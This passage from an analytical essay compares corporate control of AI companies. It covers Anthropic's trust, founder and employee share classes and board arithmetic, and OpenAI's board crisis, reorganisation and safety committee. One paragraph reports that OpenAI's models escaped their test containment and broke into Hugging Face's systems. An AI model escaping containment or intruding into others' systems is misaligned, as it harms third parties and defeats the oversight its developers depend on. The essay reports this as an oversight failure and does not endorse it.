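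This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found no cluster of companies just below 2,000 employees and no sign that companies slowed their hiring as they approached that threshold. But a company that has become an SE doesn't need to stay below 2,000, so a test that looks for a cluster there won't detect it. Their data also end in 2008, when the SE was still new.

Founders could hardly have delayed incorporation to escape the one-third rule in 1994, because the compromise that ended it was reached only weeks before taking effect. The lack of a surge in new stock corporations afterward is more telling. It suggests that giving employees a third of the seats in a small company had not put many founders off. Owners may object more strongly to parity, where employees hold half the seats.

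### Why owners might resist a rule that does little harm

Jensen and Meckling argued that if codetermination were efficient, companies would adopt it voluntarily. Almost none do, so in their view it must be wasteful. Other economists have pointed out that companies might reject codetermination even if it were efficient. In a model by Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear, described by Addison and Schnabel, codetermination increases a company's total output but increases the employees' share even more, leaving less for shareholders.

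Suppose Marlow creates €100 million a year, with €40 million going to the owners and €60 million to the employees. If employee seats raise the total to €105 million but reduce the owners' share from 40 to 36 percent, the owners get €37.8 million and the employees get €67.2 million. Ines would be right to resist the change out of self-interest, even though it makes Marlow more productive.

David Levine and Laura Tyson gave a different reason why companies might not adopt codetermination on their own. They argued that it may work best in a company that protects staff from dismissal and keeps pay fairly equal. The first company to offer these terms would attract people who wanted to avoid hard work and lose its best employees to competitors that paid them more. So no company would want to go first, even though all might be better off if every company adopted the system.

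Neither model has direct support in the German data. The pay results count against Freeman and Lazear's version, at least for one-third seats, since employees did not obtain a larger share. A simpler explanation accounts for most of the facts. If employee seats leave shareholders about as well off as before, as Kim and colleagues found, owners have no reason to add them voluntarily. Some will still pay a lawyer to avoid having to consult employee representatives, who may one day win a vote.

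### Weak power or useful cooperation

*What Does Codetermination Do?* offers three explanations for the small effects. The first is that employee representatives have little power, because a united shareholder side can outvote them. In surveys, representatives tend to say they have little influence except over immediate working conditions. The second is that European companies already consult their staff informally, whether or not the law gives employees board seats. The third is that unions, collective agreements and labour law have already secured most of what employee representatives could ask for.

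The third explanation has the least support. If it were right, employee seats should raise pay most in industries where few companies follow collective agreements. Jäger and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

A more favourable reading is that the two sides cooperate, and that employees use their influence to make the company last rather than to raise their pay. In 2004 Berthold Huber, a trade unionist on the board of Siemens who later led Volkswagen's board for a few months, said the focus was on "the long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations". The higher capital stock in companies with employee seats is consistent with this, but also with managers and employees building up the company at the owners' expense. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without data on dividends.

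Employee representatives' weak power is the better explanation for pay in companies where they hold one-third of the seats. It does not explain why boards split equally between employees and shareholders seem to have protected skilled staff from layoffs, since the shareholder side could have forced the layoffs through with the casting vote. Shareholder representatives may have wanted to avoid a confrontation, or employees may have accepted lower wages in exchange for the protection. Such an exchange would have benefited both sides, and a study of profits alone would have found no effect.

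An average can also hide influence that matters only occasionally. Companies with parity kept about 8 percent more staff in troubled periods, but those periods made up only about 6 percent of the observations. Averaged over all years, the difference would be about half a percent, too small for most studies to distinguish from zero.

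## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and employees who can settle a dispute

Shareholders of a large German company give up half the board seats to employees but keep the deciding vote. Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say in who sits on the board or who holds the deciding vote. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control the election of the others. Employees vote on a short list of matters, reportedly including some disputes over the trust's choices.

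Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 each. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. Google invested about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, about $1 billion. Investors got very little influence for their money. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of the listed shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

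### Who holds the seven seats

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who held the board's seats in early October. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, filed on 26 October, set out who would fill them once the company was listed.

| Director in early October 2026 | Who chose the director before the listing | Who fills the seat after the listing |
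|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | General vote, controlled by the founders |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common shareholders | General vote, controlled by the founders |
| Yasmin Razavi, venture investor | Preferred shareholders | General vote, controlled by the founders |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Trust | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | Trust | Trust |
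| Chris Liddell, former White House official | Trust | Trust |
| Nobody, since May 2026 | Trust | Trust |

Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Jay Kreps, a software executive, held the seventh seat until he resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October. One of the trust's own five seats was also empty in October, but this does not affect the count of board votes.

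The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which means a majority of the seats. It does not guarantee that the trust's directors will outnumber the others at any particular meeting. If the trust leaves a seat empty, the other directors may outvote its own, even though it still has a majority of the seats.

Before the listing, outside investors could choose one director through their preferred stock, but the trust and the founders can now elect the whole board between them, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders may keep Razavi or another investor on the board, but investors can no longer require this.

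### The founders' share

The founders' control depends on a single Class F share. It earns nothing, but it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The share belongs to a company owned by the seven founders: the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. They decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them can decide those matters.

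Public shareholders decide only when the founders can't produce a majority. The Class F votes then follow the split among the Class A shares, which the public can buy. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders favour it by 60 to 40. The Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven founders together owned roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Together they would then own about 2 percent of the company but still have 50.1 percent of the general votes.

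This is close to what Ines did at Marlow when she gave her shares to a hospital and kept one special share. But she could still pick all five directors, while Anthropic's founders can pick only three of seven. Donating shares also does not necessarily transfer their votes. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to documents attached to the filing and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

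Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest business partners, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote unless the law requires one. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent. A buyer of Class N shares who is unconnected to Anthropic would normally receive voting Class A shares in exchange, but this would not increase the 49.9 percent of the vote that all Class A holders share.

### What the trustees can do

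The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one Class T share, which has no economic value and no vote on general matters but lets the trust elect certain Anthropic directors and remove them. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the board had five seats. The trust was to fill one at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

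The trust is legally a purpose trust, which means its trustees manage it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect them. Here the intended beneficiary is humanity, which cannot sue, so the trust agreement determines who can enforce the trustees' duties.

Four people served as trustees in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
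- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the partners in Bosch's voting trust do. The Bosch partners have included company managers, whereas Anthropic says its trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. Stubbs's earlier connection to Anthropic was much weaker than a shareholding. He helped obtain access to Claude and other models for Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

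Because the trustees choose each other, neither the founders nor the employees can simply vote them out. Their one-year terms make it easy for them to drop a colleague. With only four in office, they could split evenly over whom to put on the company's board.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in a Swiss magazine, says the trust can stop company decisions. This is misleading if it implies that trustees have their own veto. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and executives, and they receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares.

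Suppose Anthropic's executives planned to transfer a powerful model to another company. The trustees would get advance notice and could explain their objections to the directors they had elected. They could not order those directors to vote a certain way, because directors owe no special duty to whoever elected them. If the directors agreed with the trustees and had enough votes, the board could block the transfer. If they disagreed, the trust could try to replace them before the transfer went ahead. Finding new directors takes time, so the length of the notice period is important.

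### Four votes to three, or three to three

When every seat is filled, the trust's directors can outvote the others by four to three. They could in principle delay a model that the founders wanted to release, or replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders' 50.1 percent would not help them, because it counts in stockholder votes, not board votes.

If one trust seat is empty, a vote that splits the two groups is tied at three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke the tie, provided he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. So from May 2026, three directors chosen by the trust could not win a vote if the Amodeis and Razavi all opposed them.

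In Germany the casting vote belongs to a chair who cannot be an executive, whereas Anthropic gave it to the executive whom the board is supposed to oversee. The conflict-of-interest exception should have prevented him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but it would not have stopped him from breaking one over a product he had recommended.

This rule may no longer be in force. Anthropic had to change its charter again to create the Class F and Class E shares, and it could have removed or rewritten the tie-break then. Without the tie-break, a tied motion fails, as it did at Marlow before the chair had a second vote.

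The effect of a tie then depends on which side needs a majority. If executives may release a model without the board's consent, the trust's directors need a majority to stop them, so a tie lets the release go ahead. If the release requires the board's approval, the executives need the majority, and a tie blocks it. Under the old tie-break, the chief executive would have won either vote.

| Board vote on delaying a model | For delay | Against delay | Result |
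|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled, both groups united | 4 | 3 | Model delayed |
| One trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Chief executive decides under the old charter, and otherwise the motion fails |
| All seats filled, one trust-elected director opposes delay | 3 | 4 | No delay |
| One trust seat vacant, one other director supports delay | 4 | 2 | Model delayed |

More generally, if *a* of the trust's directors vote with the other group and *b* of the others vote with the trust's, the trust's position receives 4 − *a* + *b* votes on a full board and the opposing position receives 3 − *b* + *a*. The trust's position therefore wins whenever *b* is at least as large as *a*. With one trust seat vacant, it wins only when *b* is larger than *a*. A trust director's absence from a meeting has the same effect.

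The calculation assumes that the trust's directors would vote together, which they may not. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are not obliged to agree with each other or with the trustees, and they might find the founders more persuasive. Anthropic has made Hastings its lead independent director and put the other two on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. This gives people chosen by the trust a prominent role in the board's work on safety, but it does not show how they would vote if safety were expensive.

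### When employees vote

The employees' Class E shares carry no economic rights, and co-founders do not receive them. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says only that holders can vote on "certain limited matters". A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would break ties on some corporate issues.

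The most important of these is a dispute over the trust's directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The reported procedure applies to "designated" directors among those the trust elects:

1. The trust chooses a designated director, or decides to remove one without cause.
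2. The board's nominating committee accepts or refuses the decision.
3. If the committee refuses, employees settle the dispute with their Class E votes.

This is much narrower than codetermination. German employees elect their own representatives, whereas Anthropic's employees don't nominate anyone or start the process. If the committee accepts the trust's decision, employees don't vote, even if most of them object. As reported, the procedure also lets the trust remove a designated director for cause without asking the committee.

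Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq would normally require the committee's members to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. The trust's power over the board helped a founder join the committee that can challenge the trust. She does not control the committee alone. If the board appoints the committee's members by ordinary majority, the trust's directors can choose them, as long as all four of the trust's seats are filled.

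The prospectus cover does not give the number of designated directors or the majority the employees need. The number designated may matter less than it seems, because the trust has a majority of only one. It can lose that majority over a single designated seat, though only while the employees support the committee. Suppose just one of the trust's four directors is designated. If the employees reject the trust's candidate for that seat and it stays empty, the board is split three to three. If they stop the trust from removing a designated director who has begun to vote with the founders, the trust's side loses four to three.

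The voting threshold could decide who wins. Suppose 1,000 employees vote and 550 of them support the trust. With a simple majority, the trust's decision stands. If the trust needed two thirds to overcome the committee's refusal, it would need 667 votes and would lose. If the committee needed two thirds instead, the trust would win even with 350 supporters. Describing the vote as a "tie-breaker" fits a simple majority best, but doesn't rule out a different threshold.

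Employees may be well placed to judge such a dispute because they know how Anthropic develops its models, and some will know whether executives have been candid with the board. The neutral member of a German steel company's board has to be an outsider and may know much less.

But Anthropic's employees are not neutral, and they could vote against the trust for several reasons. Many of them own shares or options, so a long delay could cost them money. The executives on one side of the dispute are their managers. They may also believe in the company's mission or trust the founders' judgment more than the trustees'. German law forbids a company from holding back an employee representative's career because of board work. Class E voters would need comparable protection, or at least a secret ballot, to oppose their managers without worry.

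The Class E shares may have uses beyond disputes over directors. Popular AI describes them as voting on "specified protections", which could include changes to other parts of the structure. If so, the employees would be more useful to the trust, because they could help defend its powers as well as limit them.

### Whether investors can switch off the trust

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's investors can overrule or abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written when the trust elected only some of the board, cites the company's statements that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or end it. In October 2026 loops read the charter and found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities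 of several other classes.

Both can be right, because the trust depends on two documents. The charter gives the Class T share its power to elect directors, and the trust agreement, which was unpublished when loops wrote, governs the trustees who vote that share. A safeguard in the charter is of limited use if shareholders can rewrite the trust agreement.

Suppose Marlow's charter gives a trust one special share that elects three of the company's five directors, and nobody can change this without the trust's consent. But the trust agreement lets shareholders with 80 percent of the votes replace the trustees. Ines has 60 percent and Jonas 30, so together they can install trustees who share their views. The new trustees then elect the directors that Ines and Jonas want, so the trust no longer constrains them even though the charter hasn't changed.

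Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement of this general kind. The company expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree on most changes. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. The reported kill switch therefore has a real basis, and loops was probably right to suspect that it was in the trust agreement.

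The terms Anthropic described in 2023 may no longer apply, since the company and the trust could have revised them for the listing. If they do still apply, the founders' new share of the vote may have changed who can use them. If the supermajority is a share of general votes, the founders could block any attempt by public shareholders to abolish the trust, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent. The founders could not easily abolish it alone either, because their own Class A shares add only modestly to their 50.1 percent.

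If the supermajority is instead measured by equity, the founders' tenth probably would not stop a united group of investors. Investors without ordinary votes, such as Amazon and Google, might then matter a great deal. The failsafe could be nearly useless to investors or a serious threat to the trust, depending on which shares count.

The trust may also have agreed to limits that apply without anyone overriding it. The charter that loops read refers to a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and loops raises the possibility that this agreement requires the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the trust can't choose directors freely even while it remains in place.

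### When founder control ends

Class F lapses when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1 percent. If only three remain, two of them could decide every general vote.

Afterwards, the Class A shareholders would choose the three directors the trust does not elect. Anthropic plans to then divide the board into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A new majority shareholder could not remove directors without cause and would have to wait for their terms to end. If each group contained one of these three seats, public shareholders could replace one of the board's seven directors each year.

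The trust would still elect most of the board, since its Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust would no longer face a group that controlled the other three seats. But if the failsafe depends on general votes, the trust would also lose the protection of the founders' veto, and investors could reach a supermajority without the founders.

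Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share also disappears or passes to someone who does not share its mission. It says these plans preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, a board chosen by different people could interpret that purpose very differently.

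### The company's case and its critics

Anthropic set up the trust so that people without a financial interest could balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. It justifies the founders' share differently, calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus. Their votes protect that mission from investors who might prefer faster returns. Staggered terms would later make a hostile takeover harder, which matters to a company that has often warned about AI falling into authoritarian hands.

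Using both groups makes some sense. The trustees have nothing to gain from a profitable but dangerous release, although they depend on others for information about what is happening inside the company. The founders know the technology and the staff, but each had shares worth billions of dollars at the offer price. However, the design works as a check only if the two groups sometimes disagree and the trust can win when they do.

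The trust has been slow to use its power. It appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, almost three years after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and Kreps left the following month, so the trust had all four of its directors in place for only weeks. The delay before April is easier to defend than the vacancy Kreps left. Anthropic had always planned to phase in the trust's power, and few people have suitable experience and no conflict of interest. But the trust has the right to fill the vacant seat itself, and leaving it empty could deprive the trust of its majority in a divided vote.

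The secrecy of the agreements is a more serious problem. AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. The appointments since then don't show this either, because founders and investors may have been happy with Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell. A vote in which the trust's directors outvoted the founders on a costly decision would be better evidence, but companies rarely disclose such votes.

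loops wants Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement, on the grounds that the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI. Private companies commonly keep agreements among their shareholders confidential, and loops accepted that it would not be very harmful for Anthropic to wait a month or two and publish them with its listing documents. The October filing did come with 33 exhibits, which disclosed a good deal about Anthropic's financing. But confidentiality is harder to justify for a trust whose purpose is to reassure the public, because nobody can assess its independence without knowing who can change its terms.

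The founders' power was a late addition. In September 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely. That is a reasonable forecast of who will have the most influence, but it underweights the trust's formal majority. The founders can defeat the trust only if they persuade one of its directors, win over the employees in a dispute, or benefit from an empty seat. In 2026 the trust let them benefit from an empty seat.

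Investors have less reason to object than one might expect. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's data on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with several share classes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class underperformed them by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the difference, because successful founders may be better able to demand extra votes. The figures also measure shareholders' returns, not whether founders with extra votes take more care with dangerous technology.

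Other critics worry that directors who do not answer to investors have too much freedom. According to Fortune (2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried made this complaint about an independent board at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose members the parent company could not easily remove. This would be the main problem with Anthropic's trust only if the trust were strong, and AI Lab Watch fears that it is weak.

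The listing will put more pressure on the structure, as Kahn expected in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), before the shares went on sale. Public shareholders cannot choose the board, but they can sell their shares, or sue if they think directors have failed to balance the company's interests properly. A $2 million stake is enough to bring such a suit. At Anthropic's offer price, that is about 24,000 shares, a tiny fraction of the company.

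Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its four members have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. The trustees mainly choose directors, and good judgment of people may be more useful for that than technical knowledge. But the two directors on the safety and risk committee come from pharmaceuticals and government, so they too will need independent technical advice when executives tell them a model is safe to release.

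## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board and a staff that reversed it

Anthropic's trust is largely untested, but OpenAI's directors used their power in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal right to do so, but he returned to the job five days later. Employees did the most to reverse the decision, although they had no seats on the board and no vote in choosing its members.

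### The right to dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so it could take $1 billion from Microsoft. The subsidiary capped investors' profits and was to give anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and elected their own successors. Microsoft eventually held 49 percent of the subsidiary without a seat on the board. OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", as Fried and Reiter recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a law paper critical of such arrangements.

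The board had six members. Altman, the chair Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. If the three insiders had voted together, the board would have split three to three. Sutskever sided with the outsiders, which gave them four votes.

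| Group | Board seats | Formal power over the dismissal | Other leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit directors | 6 | Complete | Little |
| Microsoft | 0 | None | Money, computing power and jobs for OpenAI's staff |
| Other investors | 0 | None | Future funding |
| About 770 employees | 0 | None | They could leave |

### Five days in November

The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

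Investors led by Thrive Capital began campaigning for Altman's return. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so a large payout for many of the staff was at risk. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

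On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

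The board gave way on Wednesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. He did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to stay, and two new members joined him. Microsoft gained a board observer.

The directors had the right to decide who ran OpenAI, but not who worked there. They evidently wanted OpenAI to go on without Altman, but after the letter, keeping him out would also have meant losing nine tenths of the staff. A board that cared only about safety might have accepted that loss if it had stopped dangerous work. But the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, under Altman and a board elected by investors. So even a director willing to destroy the company would have achieved little by doing so.

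### Why so many employees signed

Loyalty to Altman was surely part of the reason, but it can't explain why Sutskever signed, since he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The 700 signatures also don't show that 700 people would have left. Once most colleagues had signed, signing carried little risk, and refusing may have felt riskier.

Money is a stronger explanation, but an employee who moved to Microsoft would have helped make her own OpenAI shares nearly worthless. Suppose her shares are worth $1 million if Altman returns, $400,000 if everyone stays under the new chief executive and nothing if the staff leave. If she cares only about money, backing the threat to leave makes sense when she thinks the board is more than 40 percent likely to reinstate him. If a job at Microsoft would make up $200,000 of her loss, that threshold falls to 25 percent, since 0.25 × $1 million plus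 0.75 × $200,000 equals $400,000.

Microsoft's job offer made the threat to quit less risky for staff and more believable. It doesn't explain why they wanted Altman back, but without it the board could more easily have waited for them to calm down.

The board also did little to win people over. It accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving staff examples, and the company had three chief executives in three days. Fried and Reiter note later reports that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Employees who knew this in November 2023 might have been less sure that the board was being unreasonable.

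Later testimony supports the view that the directors had a serious grievance and badly misjudged the reaction. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman over the company's departure from its founding commitments. In a 2025 deposition for the case, Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but the verdict did not depend on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

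The law firm WilmerHale, hired by OpenAI's new board, found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned it held their seats under the settlement that brought Altman back.

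I think Microsoft's offer and the board's silence mattered most. Employees already had reasons to object, out of loyalty and for money. The offer gave them other jobs to go to, and the silence left almost nobody inside the company able to defend the decision. Their threat to resign also has limited use, because seven hundred people may make it over who leads their company but are unlikely to make it over a product's release date.

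### The reorganisation of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit with a large minority stake. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had to approve any loss of control by the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control but went ahead with removing the cap.

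When the reorganisation took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, the foundation 26 percent, and other investors and staff the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI says the foundation will receive more shares if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years.

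The foundation appoints every director, but the company's charter lets holders of two thirds of the votes not held by the foundation remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period. Fried and Reiter think this right is weak because the foundation chooses who fills the empty seats.

The right was also hard to use without Microsoft. In October 2025, shareholders other than the foundation held 74 percent of the company, including Microsoft's 27 percent. If votes were proportional to those stakes, Microsoft had about 36 percent of the relevant votes and everyone else had about 64 percent, just short of two thirds. Microsoft could therefore block a removal by itself, but it needed nearly half of the other relevant votes to remove a director. New share issues since then may have changed these figures.

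| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Appointing a company director | Foundation |
| Removing a company director | Foundation, or two thirds of the other votes within the yearly limit |
| Changing the company's mission | Company, with the foundation's written approval |
| Merging or selling major assets | Company, with the foundation's written approval |
| Releasing a model | Company, unless the foundation's safety committee stops it |

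The attorneys general also insisted on the charter's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the restructuring, says in its *November update* that OpenAI's original proposal would at best have had directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year. Delaware imposed largely the same conditions.

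These conditions give the state a larger role than it has at Anthropic, where no public official supervises the trust in this way. But the right to notice does not include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices have the will, means or political influence to police OpenAI effectively. The California agreement also lets the foundation's board decide whether the foundation gives up its special shares.

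### Two boards with mostly the same members

After the reorganisation, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors neglected the mission, the foundation's remedy would be to replace them, so its directors would have to replace themselves.

In July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Their companies are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) flags as a possible conflict of interest. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but directors who are independent of management can still have reason to want the business to grow.

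California had given OpenAI a year to ensure that a second person served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, which would fit California's condition.

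Christiano's appointment may not meet the terms of the October 2025 agreement, under which "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director at the time, so, read strictly, the agreement required an existing director to leave the company's board. His appointment still serves the condition's evident purpose, because it adds a second person who can judge the company's directors without being one of them. If nobody else has left, nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards.

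### The safety committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, or halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The committee can stop a release without winning a vote on the company's board, whereas Anthropic's trust can act only through the directors it elects.

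The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. These interventions are better evidence of working oversight than the appointment of well-known directors. But Kolter did not say how long the two requested delays lasted or how much they cost, so it is unclear whether the company would accept an expensive delay as readily.

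A more worrying case came to light in July. During security tests, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

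The break-in did not involve a public release, so it tests a different part of the committee's job. Part-time directors can hold back a finished model when executives bring it to them for approval, but they are much less likely to notice a badly contained test unless someone reports it or they have their own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this is weak evidence of how he sees the committee, but it suggests that the safety expertise is at the company.

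OpenAI has also not published the contract between the foundation and the company that determines the exact scope of the committee's power. A narrow definition of "safety and security" could leave the committee out of many risky decisions.

### A possible stock market listing

OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). It had not listed by early December.

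Going public need not weaken the foundation's control of OpenAI as long as the foundation keeps its special shares. The company needs the foundation's approval to create any other shares that carry a vote on directors. But new investors may demand changes before they buy. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

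### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter call people in the foundation's position "self-appointed mission guardians", because they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually worry that such people will give in to commercial pressure. The abstract of a legal article on LexBlog makes a similar complaint, that OpenAI did not visibly resist the US Department of Defense's demands in February 2026 despite having the most elaborate mission safeguards in the industry.

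Fried and Reiter raise the opposite worry, that guardians may do too much. A company can pay directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so guardians have no clear financial reward for serving the mission well. Investors also cannot replace them. Guardians may both harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

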